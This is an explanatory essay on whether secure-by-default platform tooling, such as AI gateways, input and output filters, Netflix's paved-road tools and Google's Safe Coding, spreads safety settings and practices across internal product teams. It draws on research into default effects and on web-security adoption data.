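# Does Secure-by-Default Platform Tooling Spread Safety Practices Across Internal AI Product Teams?

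## What is secure-by-default platform tooling, and what would count as spreading a safety practice?

Secure-by-default platform tooling is shared software whose protective settings are on unless a team turns them off. A company's central engineers, called the platform team, build it for the product teams, which use it instead of writing their own. There are often dozens of product teams, each building something for customers or staff. Where products call AI models, the shared software can include filters on model inputs and outputs, standard instructions for the model, starter projects, and a single shared connection to the firms that supply models. The hope is that a safeguard that one expert team builds once will protect every product, including those of teams that never think about it.

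The phrase "secure by default" comes from advice to software makers. In *Overview: Vulnerable by design* (2023), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partner agencies use it for products that resist common attacks "out of the box" at no extra charge, much as every new car comes with seatbelts. Such products should also make customers aware that leaving the safe settings adds risk. Inside a company, the platform team acts as the manufacturer and the product teams are its customers. This arrangement is now common. DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software organisations, found that by 2025 90% of them had an internal platform and 76% had a dedicated team to run it.

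### Where the idea comes from

Security review used to come at the end of development. Jason Chan, in *Security for High Velocity Engineering*, recalls that VMware's online services in 2009 had one release a month, which involved 12 to 18 hours of downtime and a Word document listing the steps in more than a hundred pages. A security team can inspect software that is released once a month. In 2011 Chan joined Netflix, where engineers were releasing code dozens of times a day and a security team could no longer inspect each release beforehand.

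The industry's general answer has the name DevSecOps. DevOps brings the people who write software and the people who run it into one continuous process, and DevSecOps, as NIST's *DevSecOps Practices* (2026) defines it, puts security work into every phase of that process from the outset. Netflix's particular answer was the paved road, which Chan describes as a set of "well-supported, optional solutions for common problems" that central teams provide. Optional is part of the definition. If the solutions were compulsory, he writes, they would simply be requirements. His slogan was "guardrails, not gates": a toll gate stops the car, while a guardrail keeps a moving car on the road. (AI engineers use "guardrail" more narrowly, for a check outside the model that inspects its inputs, outputs or actions and can block or change them. The word has that meaning from here on.)

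In *Secure by Design at Google*, Kern (2024) argues that developers on a large program have hundreds or thousands of chances to make the same well-known mistake, and that nobody avoids it every time. He therefore gives responsibility for preventing such mistakes to the people who design the languages, libraries and deployment systems. Training and coding guidelines had not been enough at Google, even with bug-hunting afterwards.

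### A customer-service assistant

An imaginary retailer has a hundred products that call AI models. One is a customer-service assistant. When a customer writes that a parcel is late, the assistant looks up the order, a model from an outside supplier drafts a reply, and the customer reads it.

The assistant's team began with a template, a starter project that it copied and now owns. The template included basic code, configuration and a standard prompt instructing the model to keep to orders, deliveries and refunds. Xebia, a consultancy, describes the equivalent in ordinary software, in which every new service starts from one template and passes through the same automated build and vulnerability scan.

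The assistant's code reaches the model through a wrapper, which is shared code that adds guardrails, logging or standard instructions to the model call. Atlassian, a workplace-software company, gives its developers this kind of kit, with built-in retries and error handling. The wrapper sends the request to an AI gateway, a central service through which all the company's applications send requests to models. At Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Southeast Asia, the gateway checks the internal key that arrives with a request, replaces it with the supplier's key, forwards the request and stores a record of the exchange for audit. Atlassian reports more than 40 teams on its gateway, and Grab reports more than 300 use cases.

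The guardrail can sit in the wrapper or in the gateway. Uber's *Navigating the LLM Landscape* (2024) describes one that removes personal data in a gateway used by close to 30 teams, including customer support. Before a request reaches the outside model, the filter replaces names with numbered placeholders, such as ANONYMIZED_NAME_0 and ANONYMIZED_NAME_1, and phone numbers with placeholders of their own. The gateway then restores the real names in the reply.

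This had a price. On requests of a few thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process) the filter alone could add several seconds, until Uber's engineers changed the model behind it and cut the delay by more than 80%. Answers suffered as well, since a model that receives "Who is ANONYMIZED_NAME_0" has little to go on. Uber's engineers were encouraging teams to use models on Uber's own servers, which did not need the filter, and were considering whether suppliers' security assurances might let them drop it altogether. So a platform team can retire a default too. (Uber has since built AI Guard, a central platform that intercepts model traffic to enforce safety and policy rules across its products, according to an RSA Conference session description from 2026.)

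Where a safeguard is placed also determines when products get improvements to it. If the retailer's platform team improves a filter in the gateway, every product that uses the gateway gets the improvement at once. The assistant gets an improved wrapper only when the assistant's team installs the new version. An improved template affects only projects started from it afterwards, so the assistant keeps its old prompt until somebody edits it.

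### Five strengths of a safeguard

"We have a filter" can mean very different things, depending on what a team must do to be without it.

| Strength | If the assistant's team does nothing | How the team could end up without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Available on request | No filter runs | By doing nothing |
| On, with free opt-out | The filter runs | The team changes a setting |
| On, with opt-out by approval | The filter runs | Someone outside the team agrees to the change |
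| Floor | A minimum filter runs, which the team may tighten | The team leaves the platform |
| Only technical route | The filter runs | It cannot: unfiltered requests do not reach a model |

The right-hand column shows two ways a team can escape a default. In an opt-out, the team stays on the platform but weakens or switches off the default. In a bypass, it avoids the platform entirely, for instance by opening its own account with a model supplier and calling the model directly. A floor prevents opt-outs but not bypasses.

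A platform can enforce some safeguards and leave others to product teams, so the strength of a default has to be judged for each safeguard separately. Grab's gateway is the company's de facto way to reach AI models, and it controls access strongly: every new use case needs a short written proposal and a checklist, which the platform team reviews. But when Grab described the system, services that handled customers' text still had to set up their own guardrails, and built-in filters were only planned. A count of 300 use cases on the gateway therefore doesn't show how many products have a filter.

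*The Race to Make a Business of Secure Defaults*, from the security newsletter tl;dr sec, gives several reasons to expect teams to keep a default even though they can freely opt out: any change takes effort, people prefer the settings they already have, they discount future benefits, and they read a default as expert advice. The stated aim is for 95% of people to stay on the paved path, with only exceptional cases leaving, but how close real teams come to that figure has to be measured.

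*An Overview of Google's Commitment to Secure by Design* describes a clear case of opt-out by approval. Google's application frameworks require an expert's review before a developer can change a critical safe default. Its central build system also restricts which code may call certain risky low-level functions, and domain experts review every addition to the list of exceptions. The far end of the scale is what Kern calls safe coding, where code that breaks the rule will not compile. Some of Google's strictest systems still let engineers change a production environment in an emergency, through an audited "break-glass" mechanism.

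A product's name is a poor guide to whether a setting is a floor or a default. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* documents a feature of Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and model responses. Developers cannot create or update a filter configuration that is less strict than the floor settings. But an administrator can give a single project its own custom settings, which override those inherited from the wider organisation, or can choose an option named "Disable". Another option logs violations without blocking them. If only the central security team has permission to edit these settings, they are a real floor for the assistant's team. If the assistant's team also has that permission, they are a default it can freely opt out of.

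Each step up the scale makes opting out harder, which makes bypassing the platform more attractive as long as a bypass is possible. DORA warns that central teams which dictate rigid standards often drive developers to workarounds outside official systems. Even if every team on the platform respects a floor, it may protect less than a default that teams can freely opt out of if it has pushed the riskiest teams off the platform.

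### Spreading a setting and spreading a practice

If the retailer's platform team turns on a filter for personal data in the gateway, the assistant's customers are better protected immediately, but its developers may not know that the filter exists. The setting has spread without anyone on the product team changing how they work.

The people who developed paved roads largely intended this. Chan describes talking to someone whose chief technology officer wanted every engineer to think "security first". Chan wanted almost the opposite, for developers to concentrate on the work they were hired to do. The average engineer stayed at Netflix for only 18 to 24 months, and Chan did not want to spend that time on security training. In *The Show Must Go On*, Hasnain quotes Netflix's account of one successful gateway, whose users "didn't necessarily care" that security had been the original motive.

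A practice is something a team does itself and would keep doing if the default disappeared. The difference between a practice and a default setting matters when a product does something the platform team didn't foresee. Suppose the retailer lets its assistant issue refunds. A team relying only on the default would still have just a filter for names and phone numbers, which doesn't stop a customer from talking the model into refunding an order that never existed. A team with the practice would consider that risk, test for it and perhaps limit refunds.

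Settings and practices call for different evidence. A platform team can count settings from its own configuration records. Evidence of a practice has to come from what teams do where the platform supplies nothing, such as whether they add their own check to a product that runs elsewhere. Some platform teams try to spread both. Grab's reviews are partly meant to make teams aware of the risks, and its platform team accepts some of the responsibility for that awareness. When Chan's team at Netflix found passwords and other secrets in code, it first built a supported way to store them, then campaigned for developers to use it, and only then began alerting engineers to the old habit. The team was asking developers to change how they worked, which a platform team doesn't do when it only adds a silent filter.

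For a setting or a practice to count as spread, the platform must also lead teams to do something they would not have done without it. If forty teams would each have written a decent filter anyway, a shared one has saved them work without making their products much safer.

### A chain of four factors

How much does a spread setting protect? Four quantities decide it:

protection = coverage × share kept × share still current × effectiveness

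Coverage is the share of products, or of total risk, that runs through the platform. The share kept is the portion that remains after teams opt out. The share still current is the portion that remains after drift, the gradual loss of a protection as code, settings, models or the default itself change. Effectiveness is the share of harmful exchanges that the filter stops where it is on and up to date.

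With invented numbers for the retailer, 90 of its 100 products use the gateway. Of those, 93% keep the filter on, which leaves about 84. Of those, 95% have a current version, which leaves about 80. The filter stops 80% of harmful exchanges in these products. Then

0.90 × 0.93 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 0.64

and the filter stops about 64% of harmful exchanges across the company, provided that harm is spread evenly over the products. None of the four numbers looks alarming by itself, and more than a third of the harm still gets through.

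Harm is seldom spread evenly. A product may be off the platform because it came with an acquired business, or because it is a voice service that cannot wait for a slow filter, and there is no reason to expect such products to be of average risk. Suppose the ten products off the gateway carry half of the company's total risk. Coverage by risk is then 0.50, and

0.50 × 0.93 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 0.35

The platform team's dashboard would show 90% coverage in both cases. In the second case, even a perfect filter that every team on the gateway kept and updated would stop only half the harm.

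Each factor is conditional on the one before it, so the 93% is a share of the products on the gateway, and the 95% is a share of the products that kept the filter. If the platform team reports that 88% of the products on its gateway run the current filter, that figure already accounts for the opt-outs (0.93 × 0.95 ≈ 0.88), and multiplying it by 0.93 again would count them twice. Effectiveness should likewise be measured in the products that kept the filter, because a filter that stops 80% of attacks in a general test may stop far fewer in those products if their traffic is different. The other factors also need to be weighted by risk, since one opt-out by the assistant can matter more than ten by internal tools.

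Multiplying the four numbers together gives a result that includes only what the shared default stops. If a team opts out and installs a better filter of its own, its customers are safe, but the team adds nothing to that result.

### One company, cloud customers and app stores

Hardly anyone has measured all four factors in one place. Combining coverage from one study with the opt-out rate from another may be misleading, because the numbers come from three kinds of setting, and the owner of the default has different powers in each.

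When a platform serves teams inside one company, its owner may be able to see, block and rewrite their code. Google keeps the code for most of its large services in one shared repository. Its central teams can check that code as it compiles, refuse risky calls, and automatically move old code across the whole codebase to safer functions. A cloud provider's customers are separate businesses with their own administrators. The provider can set the default and see much of the configuration, but it cannot rewrite a customer's application, and the customer can switch to another provider. An app store's owner can inspect an independent developer's finished app and refuse to list it, but it sees little of how the developer built the app and cannot repair the code.

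Google's handling of logins illustrates the gap between the first two. It adopted physical security keys for its internal systems in 2013 and now requires everyone with access, including contractors, to use one. Its cloud customers got defaults that they could adjust, and compulsory two-step login, a weaker form of the same kind of protection, was planned for them more than a decade later. Google would encourage customers to use it near the end of 2024, require it from 2025 for people who log in with a password, and extend the requirement later that year to those who sign in through another identity service.

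A high rate of kept defaults at Google may thus owe more to expert review and a shared repository than to the convenience of the safe setting, and a company without them should not expect to match it. A high opt-out rate among app developers may come from people who have never met the platform's owner and don't answer to anyone there, so it is a poor guide to how colleagues under the same chief executive would behave. Internal platform teams also differ in how much control they have. The retailer's platform team may have a gateway but no access to the product teams' code, and for anything outside the gateway its position is then closer to a cloud provider's than to that of Google's central teams.

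## Does making the safe way the default get it adopted?

Netflix first made a safeguard for cloud permissions optional, then applied it by default unless developers objected. Netflix's software runs on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, where each application has a role, a set of permissions that determines which data and services it can reach. An attacker who takes over an application also gets its permissions, so security engineers want each role to have only the permissions the application needs, a principle they call least privilege.

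Netflix's Repoman showed developers which permissions their applications weren't using and offered a button to remove them. Hardly anyone used it. Its successor, Repokid, removed unused permissions by default and let developers opt out. Thomas (2022), in *Productizing Security For Leverage and Scale*, lists Repoman among the Netflix security projects that "didn't go so well" and presents Repokid's approach as the lesson.

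### From Repoman to Repokid

In Farrow's *Interview with Travis McPeak* (2018), the engineer behind Repokid explains why permissions pile up. AWS has thousands of them, and even specialists can struggle to tell which ones an application needs. A developer adds a permission when something won't work without it, but has no reminder or incentive to remove it later. A security team could remove unneeded permissions, but it doesn't know when an application has changed, so in practice it reviews the important applications by hand and ignores the rest.

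When a developer creates an application, Netflix's deployment tool gives it a role with a standard set of low-risk permissions. Bengtson and McPeak, in *Reducing Risk of Credential Compromise @Netflix*, estimate that this set covers 90% to 95% of cases, and they accept that it gives many applications more than they need. The estimate describes how well the starting set fits, not how many teams stay with Netflix's tools. Requests for unusual or dangerous permissions still go to manual review. Repokid collects AWS's records of what the application uses and, after a fixed period, removes unused permissions from the role, so an abandoned application ends up with none.

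Suppose the retailer ran Repokid, and its customer-service assistant began with permission to read orders, store files and send emails. If the records show that the assistant only reads orders, Repokid removes the other two permissions. If the team later wants the assistant to email receipts, it asks for that permission and gets it back after a short conversation. McPeak sees little need for a longer review, because Repokid will remove the permission again if it goes unused. Security Boulevard's *Least Privilege Automated and Gift Wrapped for You* (2021) describes a further step, in which developers recover permissions through a self-service tool, ConsoleMe.

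On the scale of five strengths, Repoman was available on request and Repokid was on by default with free opt-out. This comparison is better than most because both tools had the same aim in the same company, so Netflix's culture or the quality of its developers can't easily explain why Repoman failed and Repokid was adopted.

But Repokid changed more than the default. A developer who pressed Repoman's button got no visible benefit and took a small risk of breaking a working application. With Repokid, the security team took on both the work and the risk. After some internal debate, the team chose to tell developers about changes in advance. Developers could postpone or block a change ("We're not going to force it on you," McPeak said). The team also excluded the few applications that need a permission only rarely, and it could restore an earlier set of permissions at the push of a button.

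Developers also lost very little by keeping Repokid's default, since it removed only things their applications weren't using. Another Netflix safeguard, which made stolen credentials useless outside the company's own systems, broke some applications at first because one AWS call sometimes triggered another that the security team hadn't known about. Bengtson called the rollout "the most stressful six hours of my life", which he spent hoping that the number of people streaming Netflix wouldn't drop. A filter on AI traffic is more like the credential safeguard than Repokid, because it acts on requests that the product depends on.

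In a 2018 conference abstract, McPeak writes that Netflix was removing unused permissions "across our environment" without manual effort from developers or the security team. But neither he nor Thomas says how many users Repoman had or how many teams opted out of Repokid, so the comparison suggests which tool was adopted more widely, but not by how much.

Another company might not get the same result by installing Repokid. The program is free, but Netflix's *Repokid* documentation shows that it needs a companion program to supply usage data and a database to track roles. Security Boulevard describes a "high bar" to putting least privilege into practice, even with good tools.

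### How strong are defaults outside software?

Netflix's accounts don't include effect sizes, but research on consumers and employees does. *Social Care Insurance*, a review of why people do or don't insure themselves, describes the classic example, a study by Madrian and Shea of a US employer that began to enrol new staff in its pension plan automatically. Staff could override the default under either arrangement. A year after joining the company, 86% of staff with automatic enrolment were in the plan, compared with 49% of those without it. A later study found similar results at six companies in different industries.

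This case of automatic enrolment is quite close to a platform team's situation, since the people choosing all work for one employer and can opt out. It also casts doubt on the target of keeping 95% of people on the paved path, because 14% of the staff were still outside the plan, even though automatic enrolment is among the best-known successes of default-setting.

It was also stronger than the typical published result. *Framing the Default*, a psychology paper, cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many earlier ones) in which the average effect of a default was *d* = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. The measure *d* is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread within a group. For a yes-or-no choice, a standard approximation converts it into odds:

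ln(odds ratio) ≈ 1.81 × *d*

An effect of *d* = 0.68 multiplies the odds of choosing the default option by about 3.4. If 49% of staff would have joined the pension plan anyway, a default with this average effect would have raised that to about 77%, well short of 86%.

Even that average is uncertain. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* pooled 14 results on defaults and found *d* = 0.58, with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00. By the same conversion, an average default would raise 49% to somewhere between 57% and 85%, and the low end would be a gain of only 8 percentage points. Individual defaults can fall outside this range because the interval describes only the average.

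The published numbers are probably too high as well. Journals prefer striking results, so studies that find nothing often stay unpublished. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges and concluded that nudging works. Nudges change how a choice is presented but leave all the options open. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the same collection for the missing studies and found no remaining evidence of an effect. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also read the data very differently from Mertens and called for research to focus on when nudges work. A later review, *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, supports the sceptics' view.

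Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, find that p-hacking, the bad practice of adjusting an analysis until a result just passes the threshold for statistical significance, can offset some of the bias from selective publication. It puts many modest effects into print, whereas selection by journals alone would have let through mostly large and lucky ones. They estimate that p-hacking may have cancelled as much as 54% of this bias in the Mertens collection. The published average would then still be too high.

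All these corrections apply to a collection that mixes defaults with other kinds of nudges, so defaults could still have a real effect even if the average across the collection is near zero. The pension result is also hard to dismiss as a product of selective publication, given the six other companies. A platform team can reasonably expect a default to raise adoption, but it shouldn't count on an effect as large as the published average.

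A default can influence people's choices even when changing it takes almost no effort. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) reports an experiment in which people could easily change the preselected option in a consent request. Preselecting "Do Not Agree" about doubled the odds that people chose it. If half would have refused otherwise, roughly 68% would refuse with this default. Obstruction, which makes the other choice harder to reach, raised the odds about 2.6 times. Adding effort may therefore work better than preselecting an option, although the uncertainty ranges of the two effects overlap.

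The nudge-and-sludge analysis is less helpful on this question. Its estimate for convenience was *d* = 1.18, about double its estimate for defaults, but the convenience estimate rested on only three results and had an interval from −0.38 to 2.74. This is too little evidence to prove that convenience works better than defaults.

### Wall-E and the decision to join

A default can protect only the teams that already use the platform. Product teams often have to decide whether to use it, and Netflix's Wall-E shows what can influence that decision. Wall-E is the gateway whose users, in the passage Hasnain quotes, hadn't cared much about its security purpose. Netflix built it for its studio division, which makes the company's films and series and needed many internal applications.

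Netflix's security team wanted to simplify its own processes and raise the general level of protection. According to Thomas, application teams already faced too many requirements, and checklists made matters worse. The security team noticed that very strong login checks reduced an application's overall risk. tl;dr sec's *Securing Netflix at Scale, AWS PrivEsc Playground, Career Advice* describes how the team worked with the company's gateway team to put those checks and other protections into a shared service in front of the applications. Product teams no longer had to build a login system or prove to a reviewer that they had built one well.

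Product teams saw that Wall-E made them faster. A typical application without unusual security problems could go from an empty code repository to a working, internet-accessible service with full login protection in a little under ten minutes. A lighter security review saved developers days, sometimes weeks, on each application. Netflix's security team had no power to make anyone use Wall-E, but teams outside the studio division noticed it and wanted it too.

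Developers had to choose Wall-E, and its protections became the default only after they did, so Wall-E itself was not strictly a default. In The Secure Developer's *Developer Empathy With Jason Chan*, Chan said he wanted developers to "opt into our systems". In the chain of four factors, Wall-E's convenience is relevant to coverage, while the behavioural research on defaults is relevant mainly to the share kept.

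The lighter review rewards teams that use Wall-E, but it also means that every other route is slower, which is similar to obstruction in the cookie experiment. A company without a security review can't offer this reward. Thomas also gives the group responsible for developer productivity "a lot of the credit" for the ten minutes, so a security team without such a partner may struggle to match that time.

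One of the failures Thomas lists is a secure data storage service, which failed because it didn't solve the problem developers had. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that security alone doesn't attract users, even at Netflix. A panel summary from tl;dr sec similarly recommends adding features that developers want regardless of security, such as data on how their software is running.

### How many teams, and which ones?

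Netflix's engineers describe Wall-E's adoption enthusiastically but don't quantify it. Thomas gives the ten-minute figure, but not how many applications adopted Wall-E or what share of eligible applications that was.

Another Netflix talk, summarised in tl;dr sec's *A Pragmatic Approach for Internal Security Partnerships*, suggests one reason. Scott Behrens and Esha Kanekar, who worked on application security there, acknowledged that not all applications used the paved road and that the security team had limited visibility into those that didn't. The team was still building the application inventory it needed to measure adoption properly. It reviewed three years of critical vulnerabilities and judged that 20% would have been less severe if the application had adopted the paved road's login protection.

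According to the same talk, the security team chose partners partly by risk, but it also checked that each team was willing to work with it and came back later to those that weren't. This is a sensible way to run a programme, but it means willing teams come first, which makes early adoption figures hard to interpret. Those teams may be more careful to begin with, or may simply have applications that fit the platform. Comparing them with the teams that stayed away would attribute to the platform differences that existed before adoption.

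Teams with unusual needs may never adopt the platform. Thomas warns of "paved roads next to steep cliffs", which quickly alienate teams that have to be different. He also notes that a change can feel like a migration when it should feel like an upgrade. The retailer's voice service has such a need because it can't wait for a slow filter, and a ten-minute setup for ordinary applications doesn't help its team.

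Conference talks also favor successful platforms, because firms rarely send engineers to describe one that nobody wanted. Thomas's frank list of failures is unusual. The engineers at these firms aren't typical either. In *Does Next-gen AppSec Require Next-gen Developers?*, Miessler points out that companies such as Netflix select for technical skill and responsibility, while many ordinary companies rely heavily on contractors with little vetting. He worries that methods from the first group won't suit the second.

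He may be right about optional tools, which depend on developers recognising that they are worth using. The opposite could be true of real defaults, because a developer who is busy, inexperienced or about to leave is less likely to change a setting, and so more likely to keep the safe one. The Netflix accounts can't settle this because they all come from the same unusual workforce.

### What happened on a million websites

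Websites are a much larger and more varied population, and outsiders can count them. Site owners are independent of the firms that carry their traffic, so they are more like a cloud provider's customers than colleagues in one company. Helme (2026) has spent a decade crawling the million most popular websites and recording their security settings. In the crawl of 13 June 2026, 819,002 sites responded.

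One of the settings, Report-To, tells browsers where to send reports of problems with a site. About 12,000 sites used it in 2020, and 289,021 did in 2026. Nearly all the growth came from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for more than a third of the responding sites and switched on a feature called Network Error Logging by default. Of the sites using Report-To in 2026, 279,362 (about 97%) direct reports to a Cloudflare address. Without them, 9,659 sites used the setting in 2026, fewer than the total in 2020.

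Content Security Policy (CSP) had no such push. With a CSP, a site gives browsers a list of the sources from which its pages may load scripts, and the browser blocks scripts from anywhere else. This can stop an attacker who has inserted code into a page. Each site has to write its own list. In 2015, 1,365 sites had a policy, and it took until 2026 for the number to reach 170,057.

Site owners probably didn't choose Cloudflare for its error logging, so the willingness of early adopters can't explain the jump in Report-To. But error logging and CSP differ in more than their defaults, because a badly written CSP can break a site, while error logging runs unnoticed. Security.txt, which is also in Helme's data, allows a fairer comparison because it is easy to adopt but site owners must add it themselves. It is a short text file that lists where researchers can report a vulnerability.

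| Feature | What a site's owner usually has to do | Sites, June 2026 | Share of responding sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-quantum key exchange (encryption meant to withstand quantum computers) | Nothing, if the provider has enabled it | 358,115 | 44% |
| Report-To | Nothing, if the site uses Cloudflare | 289,021 | 35% |
| Content Security Policy | Write a list of permitted sources and test it | 170,057 | 21% |
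| security.txt | Publish a short text file | 9,927 | 1.2% |

The easiest item on the list to do by hand is also the rarest. Cookies, the small files that sites store in browsers, show a similar pattern. Sites can protect a cookie more strongly just by adding the prefix `__Host-` to its name, but only 802 of the 314,878 sites that set cookies do so. Low effort is not enough when somebody still has to think of the task. CSP is much harder to adopt but much more common, presumably because more site owners see a reason to want it.

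Helme (2026), in *10 Years of Web Security*, draws a stronger conclusion, that every control that got easier grew and "the one that stayed manual died". He is referring to the Extended Validation certificate, which site owners have to buy and renew, and which is down to 4,186 sites. But browsers stopped displaying these certificates prominently in 2019, so buyers lost much of what they were paying for. CSP also stayed largely manual, yet its use grew more than a hundredfold. Helme's company sells CSP monitoring tools, so he has a commercial interest in the message that manual controls need attention, although anyone can check his published counts.

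The survey also gives a rough estimate of how many customers keep a provider's default. Cloudflare is listed as the server on 361,366 responding sites, and 279,362 sites have its reporting address. If the second group lies within the first, about 77% of Cloudflare's sites have the setting. The other 23% is roughly an upper limit on opt-outs, and the true rate could be far lower because some of those sites may never have had the feature on. Customers who never notice error logging also have no reason to switch it off, whereas developers have a reason to switch off a filter that keeps interrupting their product.

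The number of adopters can also overstate how well sites are protected. Of the 170,057 policies, 46.8% permit `unsafe-inline`, which lets a page run scripts written directly into it and so gives up much of the protection against inserted code. Site owners have a good reason to keep this permission, because removing it safely requires knowing every such script on every page, including those that outside suppliers add, and a mistake breaks the page. Similarly, 398,597 sites have a DMARC record, which lets a domain's owner have forged emails rejected, but 51.4% of them only monitor the forgeries.

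## Does a safe default make the software safer?

To find out whether a protection makes software safer, somebody has to count the flaws in the software, not the sites or teams that have the protection. Google has published such counts for cross-site scripting (XSS), a common flaw in websites. It has almost eliminated XSS from applications built on its standard frameworks. A framework is ready-made code that gives an application its structure and handles routine jobs such as logins and forms.

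### How cross-site scripting works

Suppose a customer types "boots" into the search box on the retailer's website, and the next page says "You are searching for: boots". The site has copied the customer's text into its HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display. HTML can also contain programs, so if the customer's text includes one, the browser runs it as if the retailer had written it.

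An attacker can exploit this by creating a link to the search page that contains a program instead of a search term, then tricking a customer into clicking the link. The program runs inside the retailer's page, where it can read the customer's private data and send it to the attacker.

Fixing one search page is easy, because the developer only has to neutralise the text before displaying it. In a large application, though, text may pass through several servers and a database first, and whoever writes the last step often can't tell whether somebody has already cleaned it. *Fighting Against XSS Attacks* (2018), a usability study of a library that programmers call by hand to neutralise text, quotes a participant who worried that after one missed place the "entire application would become vulnerable to XSS". Suppose an application has 500 such places, and its developers independently get each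 one right 99.9% of the time. The chance that all 500 are right is

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

so even these very careful developers have about a 39% chance of leaving at least one hole.

### Code that will not compile

Google's Safe Coding takes this job away from the application's developers. *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Wang, Bangert and Kern) describes how it works for code that runs in the browser.

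Google's security engineers went through the web's technical specifications and listed the functions that can make a browser run text as code. The compiler, which checks and translates code before release, now rejects any direct use of these functions without checking whether that particular use is dangerous. This keeps the check simple and fast, which matters in a codebase of more than two billion lines.

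Developers get safe replacements for the forbidden functions, and these accept only values of special types. A type is a label the compiler uses to distinguish kinds of values, such as numbers and text. The replacement for the function that writes HTML into a page accepts only values of the type `SafeHtml`, not ordinary text. There are six such types, including one for links and one for scripts.

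Only a few functions, called builders, can create a `SafeHtml` value. One accepts text that a developer typed directly into the program, which an attacker can't change. Another takes any text and removes the parts that could run. A third fills in a page template and neutralises each inserted piece according to where it appears. In simplified form, the search page could look like this:

```
page.innerHTML = searchTerm                     // does not compile
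setHtml(page, searchTerm)                       // does not compile
setHtml(page, SafeHtml.sanitize(searchTerm))    // compiles
```

The first line uses a forbidden function. The second uses the safe replacement but passes it ordinary text. The third sends the text through a builder. A developer who has never heard of XSS could write the first line, but the compiler would reject it and, where possible, suggest a fix. Google's shared repository doesn't accept code that fails to compile, so the developer can't ignore the error.

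Some applications need to do things that the ordinary builders don't allow. A separate builder for these cases converts any text into a safe type without cleaning it. The compiler forbids this builder too, except in files on Google's expert-reviewed list of exceptions. Before adding a file to the list, an expert checks that no safe function could do the job and that the code is structured so that a reviewer can establish that it is safe. The expert can approve the request, ask for changes or refuse.

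The expert review is practical only if requests are rare. Wang and colleagues counted an average of fewer than eight requests a week between October 2018 and February 2019, at a company with tens of thousands of web developers. The safe functions evidently covered almost everything developers wanted to do. Google also exempted old code automatically so that it would still compile, but by the end of 2020 fewer than 1% of its more than one million JavaScript files had an exemption.

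### What happened to the flaws

Kern reported in 2024 that Google used to find tens of XSS flaws a year in each large, complex application, such as Gmail. Ten years later, the number was in the low single digits across all applications built on the protected frameworks. Nobody had ever reported an XSS flaw in the web front end of Google Photos. In *Safe Coding*, Kern (2025) puts the average at less than one XSS report a year across hundreds of applications combined. The same approach to database queries has led to more than a decade without a reported SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a query.

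The first of these numbers is per large application, while the later ones are totals for all the framework-based applications, so the fall is even greater than it looks. It is too large to be due to chance.

Safe Coding's share of the fall is harder to determine. Google had no control group of similar teams working without it, and Wang and colleagues considered fine-grained controlled experiments too difficult at the company's scale. Google was also adding other defences against XSS in the same period. All these figures come from people who built the system. Many of the counts depend on reports from outside researchers, which could fall because fewer people were looking, but Google had paid researchers millions of dollars for XSS reports, so they had good reason to keep looking.

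Wang and colleagues found that after the compile-time check began in 2018, XSS in browser code made up a shrinking share of the serious flaws that outsiders reported. Over the same period, a growing share of those XSS reports concerned old code that didn't use the safe functions, even though the amount of exempt code was falling. If researchers had lost interest, or browsers had become better at blocking attacks, reports about old and new code should have fallen together. The growing share of reports about old code suggests that the check made new code safer, although some researchers may have searched the old code harder because they expected to find more flaws there.

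The paper also follows a single product, which had 10 reported XSS flaws of this kind in the year before it adopted the system, 2 in the year of adoption and 1 in the year after. Its team was one of the first to follow the new rules strictly and spent roughly a year rewriting old code. Such a thorough clean-up would probably have removed some flaws under any rules.

A second automatic check revealed gaps in the first. *Trusted Types* (Kotowicz, 2021) describes a browser feature that applies similar rules while a page is running. By July 2021 Google had moved 130 services to it and had seen no browser-side XSS in any of them, though the follow-up was short. Kotowicz estimated that the feature could have prevented at least 61% of the flaws that Google's source-code checks had missed. Most of the rest came from bugs in the tools that clean HTML and from an older framework with design problems.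 The migration also showed that some code reached users through non-standard build processes that the earlier check didn't cover, and that some rarely used dangerous functions were missing from its list.

Kern gives a similar example for a different type of flaw in Android, Google's phone operating system. Some programming languages allow memory flaws, which are mistakes that can let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch. Around 2019 Android's engineers began to favour writing new code in languages that prevent these flaws. Memory flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, although most of the existing code was still in the old languages. Kern also describes a dramatic reduction in the memory flaws themselves, which matters because their share could also have fallen if other flaws had become more common.

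### Why local guarantees add up

Google has too much code for experts to read it all, and the code changes every day. Kern's 2025 paper explains how reviewing a small part of the code can still protect the whole.

The retailer's assistant looks up orders by querying a database. The database call is a risky operation, in Kern's terms, because it is safe only if no text from a stranger has become part of the command. Suppose a developer writes a function, `findOrders`, that adds the text it receives to a query. `findOrders` is now risky too, because its safety depends on that text. So is any function that passes text to `findOrders`, and so on through the program. To be sure that one database call is safe, somebody may have to examine code in dozens of other files.

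Google's solution is to move the condition into a type, `TrustedSqlString`. Let *P*(*x*) mean that *x* consists only of text that developers wrote in the program itself. The argument then has three steps:

1. A piece of text that a developer typed into the program satisfies *P*.
2. If *x* and *y* satisfy *P*, so does the text that results from joining them.
3. The builders can only do these two things, and no other code can alter the result, so every value of type `TrustedSqlString` satisfies *P*.

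The database call accepts only this type, so it is safe wherever it appears. The assistant still needs to look up whatever order number the customer gives, and it can do so by sending the number separately:

```
query("SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = " + orderNumber)   // does not compile
query("SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = ?", orderNumber)   // compiles
```

The question mark is a placeholder for the customer's text, which the database treats as data and never as part of the command.

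Experts only have to verify the builders and the code around the risky calls, and they can verify each one separately. The compiler checks that everything else uses them correctly. If the retailer's developers add a hundred features, the experts have more to review only if one of them needs a new risky operation. Testing can't give the same assurance because it covers only the situations somebody thought to try.

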